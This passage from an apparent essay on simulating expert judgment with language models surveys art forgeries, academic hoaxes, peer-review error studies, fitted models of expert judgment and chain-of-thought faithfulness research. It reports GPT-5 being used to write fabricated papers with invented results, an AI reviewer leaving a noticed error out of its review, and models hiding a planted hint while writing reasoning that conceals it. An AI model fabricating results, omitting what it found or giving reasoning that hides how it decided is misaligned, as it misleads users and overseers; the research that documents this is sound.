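Arguments about style did not settle any of the four cases. Even van Meegeren's confession failed at first. He confessed in 1945 to defend himself against charges of collaboration for selling a national treasure, which he said he had faked, to Hermann Göring. Frost's *F is for Phake* quotes a press report in which the director of the Rotterdam museum called him a fantasist with a grudge against museums. To convince the court, van Meegeren painted another "Vermeer" under guard.

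A committee led by the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans then found a twentieth-century resin in the paint. According to RKD Studies' *Counting Vermeer*, X-rays also showed far fewer cracks than were visible on the surface, whereas the two patterns match in a genuine old painting. The Art Newspaper reports that van Meegeren used natural ultramarine for Christ's robe in *Emmaus* but modern cobalt blue in the picture that went to Göring. He had become careless with the paint as well as the drawing, and buyers were no longer checking.

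Material tests can fail against a forger who knows them. Van Meegeren chose his resin partly because dealers dabbed old paintings with alcohol, which dissolves fresh oil paint. The resin passed that test until Coremans looked for the resin itself. Even then, the shipping magnate Daniël George van Beuningen, who had bought *The Last Supper*, disputed the finding and sued Coremans for half a million pounds. His heirs lost the case after he died. Jean de Coen, a Belgian art historian whom van Beuningen supported, accepted that three of the biblical pictures were crude fakes but published a book defending *Emmaus* and *The Last Supper*.

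People who consult a simulated researcher already know that a language model wrote the answer, and the answer contains no pigment to analyse. They lack a test like Coremans's chemical analysis, which examined something that van Meegeren had not tried to make convincing.

### People who were right by eye

Some people did recognize the forgeries just by looking at them. In October 1937, while Bredius's article was in press, agents of the dealer Joseph Duveen saw *Emmaus* in Paris and cabled New York that it was a rotten fake. Willy Auping, a curator at the Kröller-Müller Museum, wrote in his diary that *The Washing of the Feet* was so bad and crude that attributing it to Vermeer was absurd. The Rijksmuseum had bought that picture for 1.3 million guilders, according to Artdaily's *Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen announces new findings on Van Meegeren's forgeries*. The art historian J. Q. van Regteren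 Altena also thought it was a modern fake, although he had accepted *Emmaus*.

Claims of this kind made after 1945 deserve less weight. In a 1951 letter to The Spectator, for example, the writer claimed to have shown in 1932 that the spinet picture was not a Vermeer and that its paint was not yet dry. Auping's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time.

The New York Review of Books also describes earlier successes by connoisseurs. In 1908 the Philadelphia collector P. A. B. Widener asked Cornelis Hofstede de Groot why his catalogue of Dutch paintings omitted Widener's three Vermeers. De Groot inspected the collection and called in five other leading experts. They concluded that most of the 93 paintings Widener had bought from one dealer were fakes or otherwise worthless. In 1882 the Dutch official Victor de Stuers recognised *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, then unattributed, as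 a Vermeer at an auction, and a friend bought it for about two florins.

The same people also made bad mistakes. De Groot authenticated a fake Frans Hals, and the historian Otto Kurz later thought that one look at a photograph should have been enough to reject it. Kurz's reason was that the forger had copied Hals's broad, visible strokes, but Hals put every stroke in the right place to describe light, shape or character, and the forger did not. Auping's complaint that everything in the *Washing* was crude was similar, as was the later observation that the hands van Meegeren painted suggest a weak grasp of anatomy.

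Bredius listed the features of Vermeer's style and found them all in the painting, while these critics asked whether the features served their purpose. A forger can learn that Hals used thick paint without learning to see a face as Hals did, just as a simulation can learn that Sauer hedges without learning what she doubts. The critics' question takes more knowledge and time to answer, and the answer is harder to defend against a famous colleague who has already published, and Auping kept his opinion to his diary.

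### David Cope's Bach

An early machine version of these cases came from David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who began work in the 1980s on a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. Cope gave it a set of works by one composer. The program then:

1. split the works into short fragments and recorded how each one connected to the next;
2. labelled the part each fragment plays in a phrase, such as opening it, extending it or bringing it to a close;
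3. searched for "signatures", patterns of notes that recur in several of the composer's works, and kept them whole;
4. assembled fragments from different works into a new piece, in an order where the notes joined smoothly and the phrases opened and closed in the right places.

In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Johann Sebastian Bach: one by Bach himself, one by the computer program EMI, and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. The audience voted on who had written each piece. They took EMI's piece for Bach's, Bach's for Larson's, and Larson's for EMI's.

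The result became famous, but it is weaker than it sounds. Two of the six ways to match three pieces with three composers get every piece wrong, so an audience that could hear no difference would have a one in three chance of this result. The vote suggests that the listeners could not recognise Bach in one short piece, but it is little evidence of whether EMI's music was more like Bach's than Larson's was.

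Experts had trouble as well. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had doubted that a program could write moving music, played a genuine Chopin mazurka and one by the program EMI at the Eastman School of Music. By his account, most of the theory and composition teachers there picked the wrong one as the real Chopin.

EMI had no view of what a piece should express, but it reused passages in which Bach had already decided how the voices should move, so a listener who heard good judgment in the music may have been hearing Bach's. Cope supplied the rest of the judgment by choosing which works went into the program and which of its pieces were good enough to perform. He also put the program's name on its recordings, and no scholar has had to remove them from the catalogue of Bach's works.

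## Have experts accepted fluent nonsense in their own fields?

Experts have sometimes accepted fluent nonsense in their own fields, but the most famous examples, which are hoaxes, rarely show that fluency was the reason. Journals usually rely on referees, outside experts whom an editor asks to assess a submission. Referees who pass nonsense may have mistaken the style of their field for competence in it, but they may also have trusted the author's credentials, liked the conclusion or barely read the paper. Controlled experiments separate these explanations better, though most of them tested single errors or meaningless additions rather than whole papers of nonsense.

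### Sokal, the Bogdanovs and SCIgen

In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published an article in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. He used the field's vocabulary to argue that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct, and he supported the claim by deliberately misusing physics and mathematics. He then announced that he had wanted to see whether a leading journal would print nonsense if "it sounded good" and flattered the editors' politics.

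The editors of *Social Text* did not send Alan Sokal's hoax article to outside referees. They later explained that they had asked him for cuts, which he refused, and that they printed it in a special issue on the "science wars" because they welcomed a physicist's interest in their field. The article's style, its politics and Sokal's job could each have led them to publish it, and a single submission cannot show which mattered. The worst nonsense was also in physics, which was not the editors' field.

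The case of Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, French twins who presented popular science programmes on television, is a better test because physicists and mathematicians assessed their work. The University of Burgundy gave Grichka a doctorate in 1999 and Igor one in 2002, and several physics journals published their papers about the beginning of the universe. In 2002 a rumour spread online that the brothers had hoaxed the physicists as Sokal had hoaxed *Social Text*, but they insisted the work was serious. Physicists who then read the papers found correct technical terms in sentences that did not form an argument. *Classical and Quantum Gravity*, one of the journals, conceded that the paper it published fell below its standards. An internal report at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, later concluded that the theses had no scientific value.

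Roman Jackiw of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had assessed one of the theses, told the *New York Times* that it showed "some originality and some familiarity with the jargon", and that this was all he asked for. Igor had failed his first attempt, and his supervisor let him try again on condition that he publish three papers in refereed journals. The examiners could then rely on the referees, much as buyers of the later "Vermeers" relied on *The Supper at Emmaus*. The papers also drew on several specialities, so each referee may have understood only part of the argument and assumed the rest made sense to somebody else.

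In 2005, three MIT students wrote SCIgen, a program that generates computer-science papers by filling sentence templates with random jargon. The papers have graphs and references but no argument. A conference accepted one without reviewing it. In 2014 the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé found more than 120 SCIgen papers in published conference proceedings, and the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew them. *The Peer Review Process*, a review article, reports that some authors had used the program to lengthen their publication lists. Any computer scientist who read a page of these papers would notice that something was wrong, so probably nobody read them. SCIgen is therefore better evidence of publishers' carelessness than of experts' judgment.

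### Rejected hoaxes and missing controls

Hoaxers have little reason to publicise their failures. Suppose every journal in a field would accept a given nonsense paper one time in ten. A hoaxer who sends it to ten journals has a 65 percent chance of at least one acceptance, and only the acceptance will reach the newspapers.

In 2018, Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose revealed that they had sent 20 bogus papers to journals in gender studies and neighbouring fields. Journals had accepted seven and rejected six, and seven were still under review. The hoaxers used referees' comments to improve later versions, so the seven acceptances overstate how well their first drafts would have done. Some papers reported invented data, which a referee cannot detect by reading carefully.

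In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fake paper about a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it. By his count, only 36 of the submissions drew any comment on the paper's scientific faults. But he sent no sound version of the paper for comparison, and he left out subscription journals. A journal that prints anything for a fee would have accepted a sound version too, so its acceptance of the fake does not show that good prose fooled a referee.

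Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci ran nearly the opposite test in 1982. They took twelve psychology papers that good journals had published, replaced the authors and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted them to the same journals. Editors or referees recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, mostly citing serious flaws in method. If referees reject work that their own journal has already published, chance may play a large part in whether a bad paper is accepted. The hoaxes therefore show that journals sometimes accept nonsense, but we can't tell from them how often this happens or how much the writing contributed.

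### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture to professionals on a subject he knew nothing about. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on mathematical game theory and the education of doctors. Armstrong (1980) describes a lecture made up of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, followed by half an hour of discussion. The three audiences totalled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They rated the lecture favourably on a questionnaire, and none realised it was nonsense.

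The listeners knew about education but not about game theory, and the researchers had no comparison group that heard a competent lecture delivered in the same style. Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to new students and dispute the usual reading of the study. The students enjoyed the lecture, but when asked directly, most did not think they had learned anything from it. Audiences can therefore rate a speaker highly without believing what he said.

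A later experiment supplied the missing comparison. According to the abstract, which Discover reprinted, 207 students watched lectures that varied in how much they covered and in how "seductive" the delivery was, then rated the lecture and took a 26-question test. Students who saw the seductive lectures did better on the test, so a lively manner has value. But students gave fuller lectures higher ratings only when the delivery was dull. With a lively speaker, the amount covered affected their test scores but not their ratings.

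### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested a single feature of scientific style, the use of mathematics. He took the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. He chose one at random and added a sentence presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract. He paid 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees 50 cents each to rate the quality of both pieces of research from 0 to 100.

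On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it. The 84 participants with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and the 31 with degrees in other areas, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. The 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 16 participants had degrees in medicine, too few to draw a conclusion.

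The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred. Eriksson cites a related study in which Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, while neuroscientists found them no better or even worse. Both experiments suggest that people are most easily impressed by the part of a text that lies outside their own training. That would also fit the Sokal hoax, which used physics, and the Bogdanov papers, which mixed specialities. But Eriksson did not test this explanation directly, and few of his participants were experts by a journal's standards, since 88 percent had a master's degree and not a doctorate.

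Armstrong gave 32 university teachers passages from management journals in their own field, in easier and harder versions with the same content. They rated the research in the harder versions as more competent. Difficult wording raised their opinion of the substance, just as Dr Fox's charm did for his students.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

The best evidence about how experts read work in their own field comes from medical journals. Researchers take a competent paper, insert serious faults without changing how well it reads, send it to the journal's referees, and count how many of the faults the referees report.

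In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn planted eight weaknesses in a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish. The 221 referees who replied, 53 percent of those asked, commented on two of the weaknesses on average, and none found more than five. One group didn't know it was taking part in a study and did no better or worse than the others, so the referees don't seem to have missed the weaknesses because they made less effort in an artificial test.

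In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a randomised trial with about 600 BMJ referees. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of clinical trials. All the referees assessed the first paper. One group then attended a full day of training, another received a package for home study and a control group got neither. On the second paper, the trained groups found on average 2.96 and 3.14 of the nine major errors, and the control group found 2.13. Six months later, the trained groups' advantage had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

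*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a fuller analysis, reported that referees overall found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, or about three in ten. They most often found biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Several referees together find more errors than one. If three referees each had an independent 29 percent chance of finding any given error, together they would find 64 percent. The real figure would be lower, because referees tended to notice the same faults.

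Referees can miss errors in a paper and still reject it. In the control group, 76 percent recommended rejecting the second paper. As Schroter and colleagues point out, some referees probably stopped listing errors once they had enough to justify rejection. No group in the trial read the papers without the errors, so nobody knows how many referees would have rejected the originals. The referees were expert enough to sense that something was wrong, but their reports would have given an author or editor an incomplete account of the problems.

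Smaller faults can go almost unnoticed. For *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (2026), Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues asked 687 psychology academics and 113 students in 2020 and 2021 to rate an abstract about exam anxiety. For about half of them, one reported probability did not match the test result printed beside it. As the researchers had predicted, the error made no difference to the ratings, and only three people spotted it. When asked what they had based their rating on, 69 percent named something about the design and 35 percent something about the writing. But the prose was the same in every version, so the experiment can't show how much the ratings would have risen with better prose.

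### Machine-written papers and machine referees

Catherine Gao and colleagues gave blinded reviewers a mix of real medical abstracts and abstracts that an early version of ChatGPT had invented, including the numbers, from a title and a journal name. The reviewers identified 68 percent of the invented abstracts and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the real ones as generated. They were asked which abstracts a machine had written, so they could answer correctly without noticing anything wrong with the science.

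*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI referees would accept whole fabricated papers. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers with invented results from experiments nobody had run, and three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. To set a realistic acceptance threshold, the researchers had the same three models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and chose the threshold that came closest to reproducing its 32 percent acceptance rate.

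| What GPT-5 did in the paper | Papers the panel accepted | Papers with a concern about integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 39.5% |
| Chose only favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| Added elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 31.8% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 30.6% |
| Hid a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 51.7% |

The panel of models accepted the polished papers, which had consistent terms, correct cross-references and matching captions, more often than the conference accepts real submissions. The experiment does not show that the models reward polish, because it did not include equally fabricated papers with clumsy presentation. Bold claims helped a paper more than polish did. No human referees took part, and a human who saw only the text could not have known that the experiments never took place.

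A clearer failure is that the models accepted papers they had flagged as suspect. When o4-mini flagged a paper for possible fabrication, it still gave the paper a passing score at least half the time. Jiang and colleagues then told the panel to check for fabrication as part of each review. On a mixed set of 50 real and 50 invented papers, the share that drew a concern rose from 57 to 86 percent, but the share accepted also rose, from 28 to 44 percent. When o3's only task was to detect fabrication, it flagged 98 percent of the invented papers and 84 percent of the real ones.

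Experiments on shorter answers test more directly whether evaluators favor surface quality. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list each answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 9 percent of the time. The same year, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji found that human and model evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Whether better models also resist a well-presented but empty paper is a harder question, which Jiang and colleagues leave partly open.

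Machine referees miss planted errors too, and how many they miss depends heavily on the task. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in papers, describes a 2023 result by Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah, who found that models were poor at finding flaws when asked for a general review and better when asked for errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems on general reviews of 115 papers with one planted error each, and they mentioned between 15 and 27 percent of the errors. The best system, also called ProReviewer, sometimes noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

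Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. GPT-5.5's result is far above the three in ten that the BMJ referees found, but the two figures are not directly comparable. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about fifty per paper, and Litvak did not check how many were justified. A human referee who raised fifty objections to every paper would also catch more errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, counted false alarms, which neither Litvak's test nor the BMJ trial did. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also gave the twelve reviewing systems copies without the planted errors.

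These tests matter to journals and conferences because AI already writes many peer reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram Labs that AI alone wrote 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026.

A machine can also write a sound paper. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) mentions a fully AI-written paper whose scores were good enough for a conference workshop. The company Sakana AI had submitted three such papers with the organisers' agreement, and it withdrew the successful one before publication. Its system had really run the experiments, and the paper reported that an idea had not worked, so the referees who liked it had not accepted nonsense. A rule against AI prose would have excluded this paper along with Jiang's inventions, but would have let through a fabricated paper written by a person.

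### Why fluency used to work

For most of the history of journals, referees had good reason to trust fluent papers. A person who learned to write like a physicist picked up some of the reasoning on the way, as a human imitator of Sauer would. Exceptions took a lot of work. Sokal had to read a good deal of cultural theory to parody it, and the sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists before he could pass as one in writing. Economists call a feature like fluency a signal. It separates competent people from others only as long as the others find it much harder to produce.

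A calculation with invented numbers shows what happens when fluent writing no longer takes effort. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, 40 of them sound. Before language models, 90 percent of the sound papers and 20 percent of the unsound ones are fluent. With the models, all of the sound papers and 95 percent of the unsound ones are fluent. The last row also assumes that easier writing has doubled the number of unsound papers from 60 to 120.

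| | Fluent and sound | Fluent and unsound | Chance that a fluent paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before models | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Models polish nearly every paper | 40 | 57 | 41% |
| Unsound submissions also double | 40 | 114 | 26% |

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a fluent paper is sound are the odds before anyone reads it, 40 to 60, multiplied by the ratio of the two fluency rates. That ratio falls from 90/20, or 4.5, to 100/95, or 1.05. Fluency is then almost no evidence of soundness, and a referee who still trusts fluent papers as before will be wrong about more than half of them. Fluency becomes weaker evidence whenever unsound papers gain more fluency than sound ones, whatever the exact numbers. In the last row, a fluent paper is less likely to be sound than a randomly picked paper used to be.

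Checking the content can make up for part of the loss. Suppose a referee recalculates the main result, and 90 percent of sound papers and 30 percent of unsound ones pass. Of the 97 fluent papers in the second row, 36 sound and about 17 unsound ones would pass, so a paper that passes has a 68 percent chance of being sound. Referees relied on fluency partly because such checks take hours. Models may make some of these checks cheap, since GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about 30 cents a paper.

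The seven errors that all of Litvak's systems missed were omissions. In one paper, he deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Sauer's question about where the student's test questions came from would also have concerned an omission.

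## Can a model reach an expert's conclusions without the expert's reasoning?

A model can reach an expert's conclusions without the expert's reasoning, and psychologists showed this with simple arithmetic long before language models existed. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) is the classic demonstration. Paul Hoffman wanted to describe how clinicians turn a patient's test scores into a judgment.

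### Hoffman's judges

Hoffman gave two judges the profiles of 100 people, each containing the same nine pieces of information, and asked them to rate every person's intelligence. Several days later the judges rated the same profiles again. For each judge, Hoffman then found the weighted sum that best reproduced the ratings:

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + A₉X₉

Each X is a piece of information, and each A is its fitted weight for a given judge. The formula's output correlated 0.948 with Judge 15's ratings and 0.829 with Judge 18's, where 1 is a perfect match.

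The judges were not perfectly consistent either. Judge 15's two sets of ratings correlated 0.876, and Judge 18's correlated 0.836. Dividing a formula's correlation by the square root of the judge's consistency estimates how well the formula would match a perfectly consistent judge. For Judge 15 the result is 0.948 / √0.876 ≈ 1.01, so the formula reproduced practically all the consistent variation in the ratings. For Judge 18 it is 0.91, which leaves about 18 percent of the consistent variation unexplained.

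Hoffman argued that even a perfect fit would not reveal how a judge thinks. If X + Y predicts someone's verdicts, then √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the two expressions are equal whenever the sum is not negative. No ordinary test scores could show which calculation the judge performs, if either. Hoffman called a model paramorphic if it reproduces a person's judgments without reproducing the process behind them. He took the term from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite are called paramorphs because they have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures.

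The judges' own accounts of how they decided only partly matched the formulas that predicted their judgments. Hoffman had them divide 100 points among the nine pieces of information by importance. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the fitted weights. Judge 15's agreed less well, although the formula predicted Judge 15's judgments almost perfectly. Another psychologist, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores, explained that he looked for patterns and that some scores mattered only in pairs. A formula built from his description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman warned against drawing much from one man, but a developer who interviews Sauer about how she judges results and puts her answers in a prompt may get a worse copy than one who studies her decisions.

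Newer evidence suggests that experts' preferences are hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared written criteria with a model trained directly on real decisions, such as which papers a conference accepted. In peer review, creative writing and humour, the criteria captured only 61 to 85 percent of the preference that the researchers could model. The gap does not prove that reviewers have unspoken knowledge, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

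### When the copy beats the expert

A formula fitted to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists. They had used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the eleven MMPI scores to each psychologist's ratings. He used the patients' existing diagnoses only to check the formulas afterwards.

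| Correlation with the actual diagnoses | Psychologists | Formulas fitted to them |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All 29 psychologists' ratings averaged | 0.35 | 0.33 |

For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the person it imitated. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than 72 percent of the psychologists, so the advantage did not depend on fitting and testing with the same patients.

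The formulas won because people have bad days. Goldberg lists boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction as reasons why a clinician may rate the same profile differently on different occasions. A formula keeps the clinician's usual weighting and drops the random part. It also drops anything true that the clinician notices but a weighted sum cannot express. Goldberg's equation for the formula's advantage, Δ, sets the gain against the loss:

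Δ = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

G measures how closely the clinician's weighting resembles the best possible one. Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum can predict the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum can predict the clinician's judgments. C measures how often the clinician is right for reasons that a weighted sum leaves out. With the average values for all 861 patients, the gain is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 ≈ 0.072 and the loss is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 ≈ 0.046. The difference of about 0.026 is close to the advantage of 0.028 that Goldberg observed.

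The psychologists therefore saw something that the formulas did not capture, but it improved their accuracy less than their inconsistency reduced it. They would have beaten the formulas if C had been above about 0.13 instead of 0.08. The typical psychologist did beat the formula in two of the seven patient groups in the data. C averaged 0.17 in one, where the psychologist led by only 0.004, and 0.19 in the other, where the lead was 0.067.

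All these figures are low. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the diagnoses, and the best possible weighted sum reached 0.46. The exact weights may not matter much. Robyn Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that formulas giving every piece of information the same weight also outperform clinical intuition when both predict a numerical outcome from numbers. If many weightings give good answers, a good answer is weak evidence that any particular weighting was used.

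### Two rules that usually agree

Suppose Sauer's colleague Tomas Brandt accepts a result when somebody has replicated it, and a simulation of Brandt accepts a result when the sample is large. Brandt has judged 100 results in his career:

| | Large sample | Small sample |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | 48 | 3 |
| Not replicated | 2 | 47 |

Sample size and replication lead to the same verdict in 95 of the 100 cases, so the simulation's verdict matches Brandt's 95 percent of the time. If a developer tests the simulation on 20 more results of the same kind, the chance of seeing no disagreement is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A single disagreement would probably not worry anyone, since Hoffman's judges disagreed with themselves more often than that.

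Brandt then moves to a field in which researchers question language models instead of people. Collecting 100,000 answers costs a few dollars, so every study has a large sample, but only half the results replicate. The simulation accepts every result and Brandt accepts half, so they now agree 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

The same thing happens whenever the two cues become unrelated. If a share *r* of results replicate and a share *s* have large samples, the expected agreement is

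*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)

When *r* is 0.5, this comes to 0.5 for any value of *s*. If four in ten of the results people bring to the simulation are of the new kind, it agrees with Brandt on 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50 = 77 percent of cases overall. Despite that average, the simulation is no use on the new results, where Brandt's colleagues most need advice.

Hoffman's two expressions give the same answer for every possible set of ordinary scores, so which one a judge uses makes no practical difference. But Brandt's rule and the simulation's rule give different verdicts on any large study that failed to replicate. The two rules disagree on only five of the 100 past cases, so a regression on the whole set could easily attribute the effect of replication to sample size. The simulation's prose would not reveal this error, because a model that has read Brandt's papers can write "I believe it because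 it replicated" to explain a verdict that depended on sample size.

### Same choices, different weights

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found a mismatch of this kind in current models. They had twelve language models choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, after a sentence that presented the purchase as either a treat or something practical. In the theory they tested, people who see a purchase as a treat care less about price and more about quality, so they choose the premium version more often.

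Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was a treat, as people do. Sun and colleagues then varied the prices and the quality to see what each model was responding to, which was possible for ten of the twelve models. Both predicted changes appeared in 26 percent of the combinations of model and sentence, and one appeared in another 62 percent. In the remaining 12 percent, both changes were the opposite of those predicted. Sun and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so the comparison with people depends on theory and earlier consumer research.

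In *Whose Alignment?* (2026), Weller and Barkett applied Hoffman's approach to institutions. They fitted weights for 45 yes-or-no case features to 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, and did the same for ten language models that judged the same cases. They scored the similarity between each model's weights and the court's from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). The models' scores ranged from 0.84 down to −0.21. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also reproduced more of its decisions, so in this study the rate of agreement was a fair guide to how similar the weights were.

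Accuracy was no guide in their other test, on a German bank's credit decisions. Five models each judged between 44 and 54 percent of the applicants correctly, yet one approved 5.5 percent of them and another 68 percent. Half of the applicants were good risks and half were bad, so a model that approved people at random would be right about half the time however many it approved. The result shows that accuracy cannot tell bad policies apart, but it is not an example of two quite different policies both reproducing the bank's.

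Weller and Barkett also found that describing the court's weights in the prompt brought one badly matched model, GPT-5.4-nano, from −0.21 to about 0.70. This suggests that the method can help a model copy a policy that a list of weights can describe. With the bank, however, the same method left every model's weights nearly unrelated to the bank's. The fitted weights are also still paramorphic. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which fits such weights to language models that act as judges, cautions that they describe behaviour and not internal computation.

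### Simulated reasons for buying sunscreen

If a simulation captures someone's reasons, those reasons should help predict what the person does. Pandey and Jajoo (2026) tested this in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* with 94 Indian women. Each woman read about three sunscreens, rated from 1 to 5 how likely she was to buy each one, and explained why. A language model that could not see the ratings then scored each explanation on seven themes, such as price, safety and trust in the evidence. A theme scored +1 if the woman gave it as a reason to buy, −1 if she gave it as a reason not to buy, and 0 if she did not mention it.

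Pandey and Jajoo then trained a formula to predict the ratings. When it used only the women's background, their sunscreen habits and the product descriptions, its predictions were off by 0.86 points on average. Adding the women's own reasons reduced the error to 0.63. For 30 difficult cases, they also asked a language model to predict each woman's reasons from the same background information, without showing it her explanation, and fed those simulated reasons to the formula.

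| Reasons given to the formula (30 difficult cases) | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Another woman's, assigned at random | 1.85 |
| Simulated by a language model | 2.28 |

The simulated reasons were worse than no reasons, and worse than a stranger's. The model listed far too many themes. It found about 63 percent of the themes the women had raised, but only about 21 percent of the themes it listed were ones they had raised. Its usual mistake was to repeat the advertisement. For example, one woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, which counts against the product. In such a case, a simulated reason might count the natural ingredients in the product's favour, because the product description presents them that way.

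The experiment is small, and its design somewhat favors the real reasons. The women explained their ratings after giving them, so they may have made up some of the explanations to fit. The model also knew much less about each woman than it would about a researcher with thirty years of publications. The repetition of the advertisement is still a bad sign for simulated researchers, because a draft paper is also a kind of advertisement. A simulated Sauer that reads the student's memo might list the even improvement across eleven languages as a reason to go ahead, while the real Sauer would count it as a reason to wait.

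### Is the reasoning a model writes the reasoning it used?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader could compare this written reasoning with Sauer's, but the comparison is worth little if the model reached its answer some other way.

A model sometimes reaches an expert's conclusions without the expert's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into the question. The models usually gave that answer and argued for it, and almost never mentioned the suggestion, even though they would often have answered differently without it. In one case, the question was a trigonometry problem with a suggested answer of 4. Researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would produce it, although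 its written solution appeared to work forwards as usual.

How much the written steps matter seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly. They corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The corrupted step led to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Ignoring a planted mistake is good, but it also means that the answer did not depend on the written reasoning.

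A reader may not be able to tell which steps in a model's reasoning affected its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models 50 times from each step of their reasoning and recorded how often they reached the same answer. One sentence about a possible error increased that rate from about 52 to 94 percent, while a similar sentence earlier in the same solution did not change it. Other language models that read the solutions identified the important steps better than a crude baseline, but not reliably.

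These were small models, and the results do not transfer directly to the models people would use to simulate a researcher. Research questions are hard, so by Jia and Mu's result the written reasoning should matter more. But difficulty in their experiment is relative to the model, and more questions are easy for stronger models.

Models can also describe their own decisions with some accuracy. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condominium. Each character gave random weights to five features, and the training examples never stated those weights. The researchers then asked the model how much weight it gave each feature, as in Hoffman's 100-point exercise. Its answers correlated 0.54 with the weights they inferred from its choices. GPT-4o without this training scored 0.10, so common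 sense does not explain the result. When the researchers also trained the model to report its weights accurately for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74.

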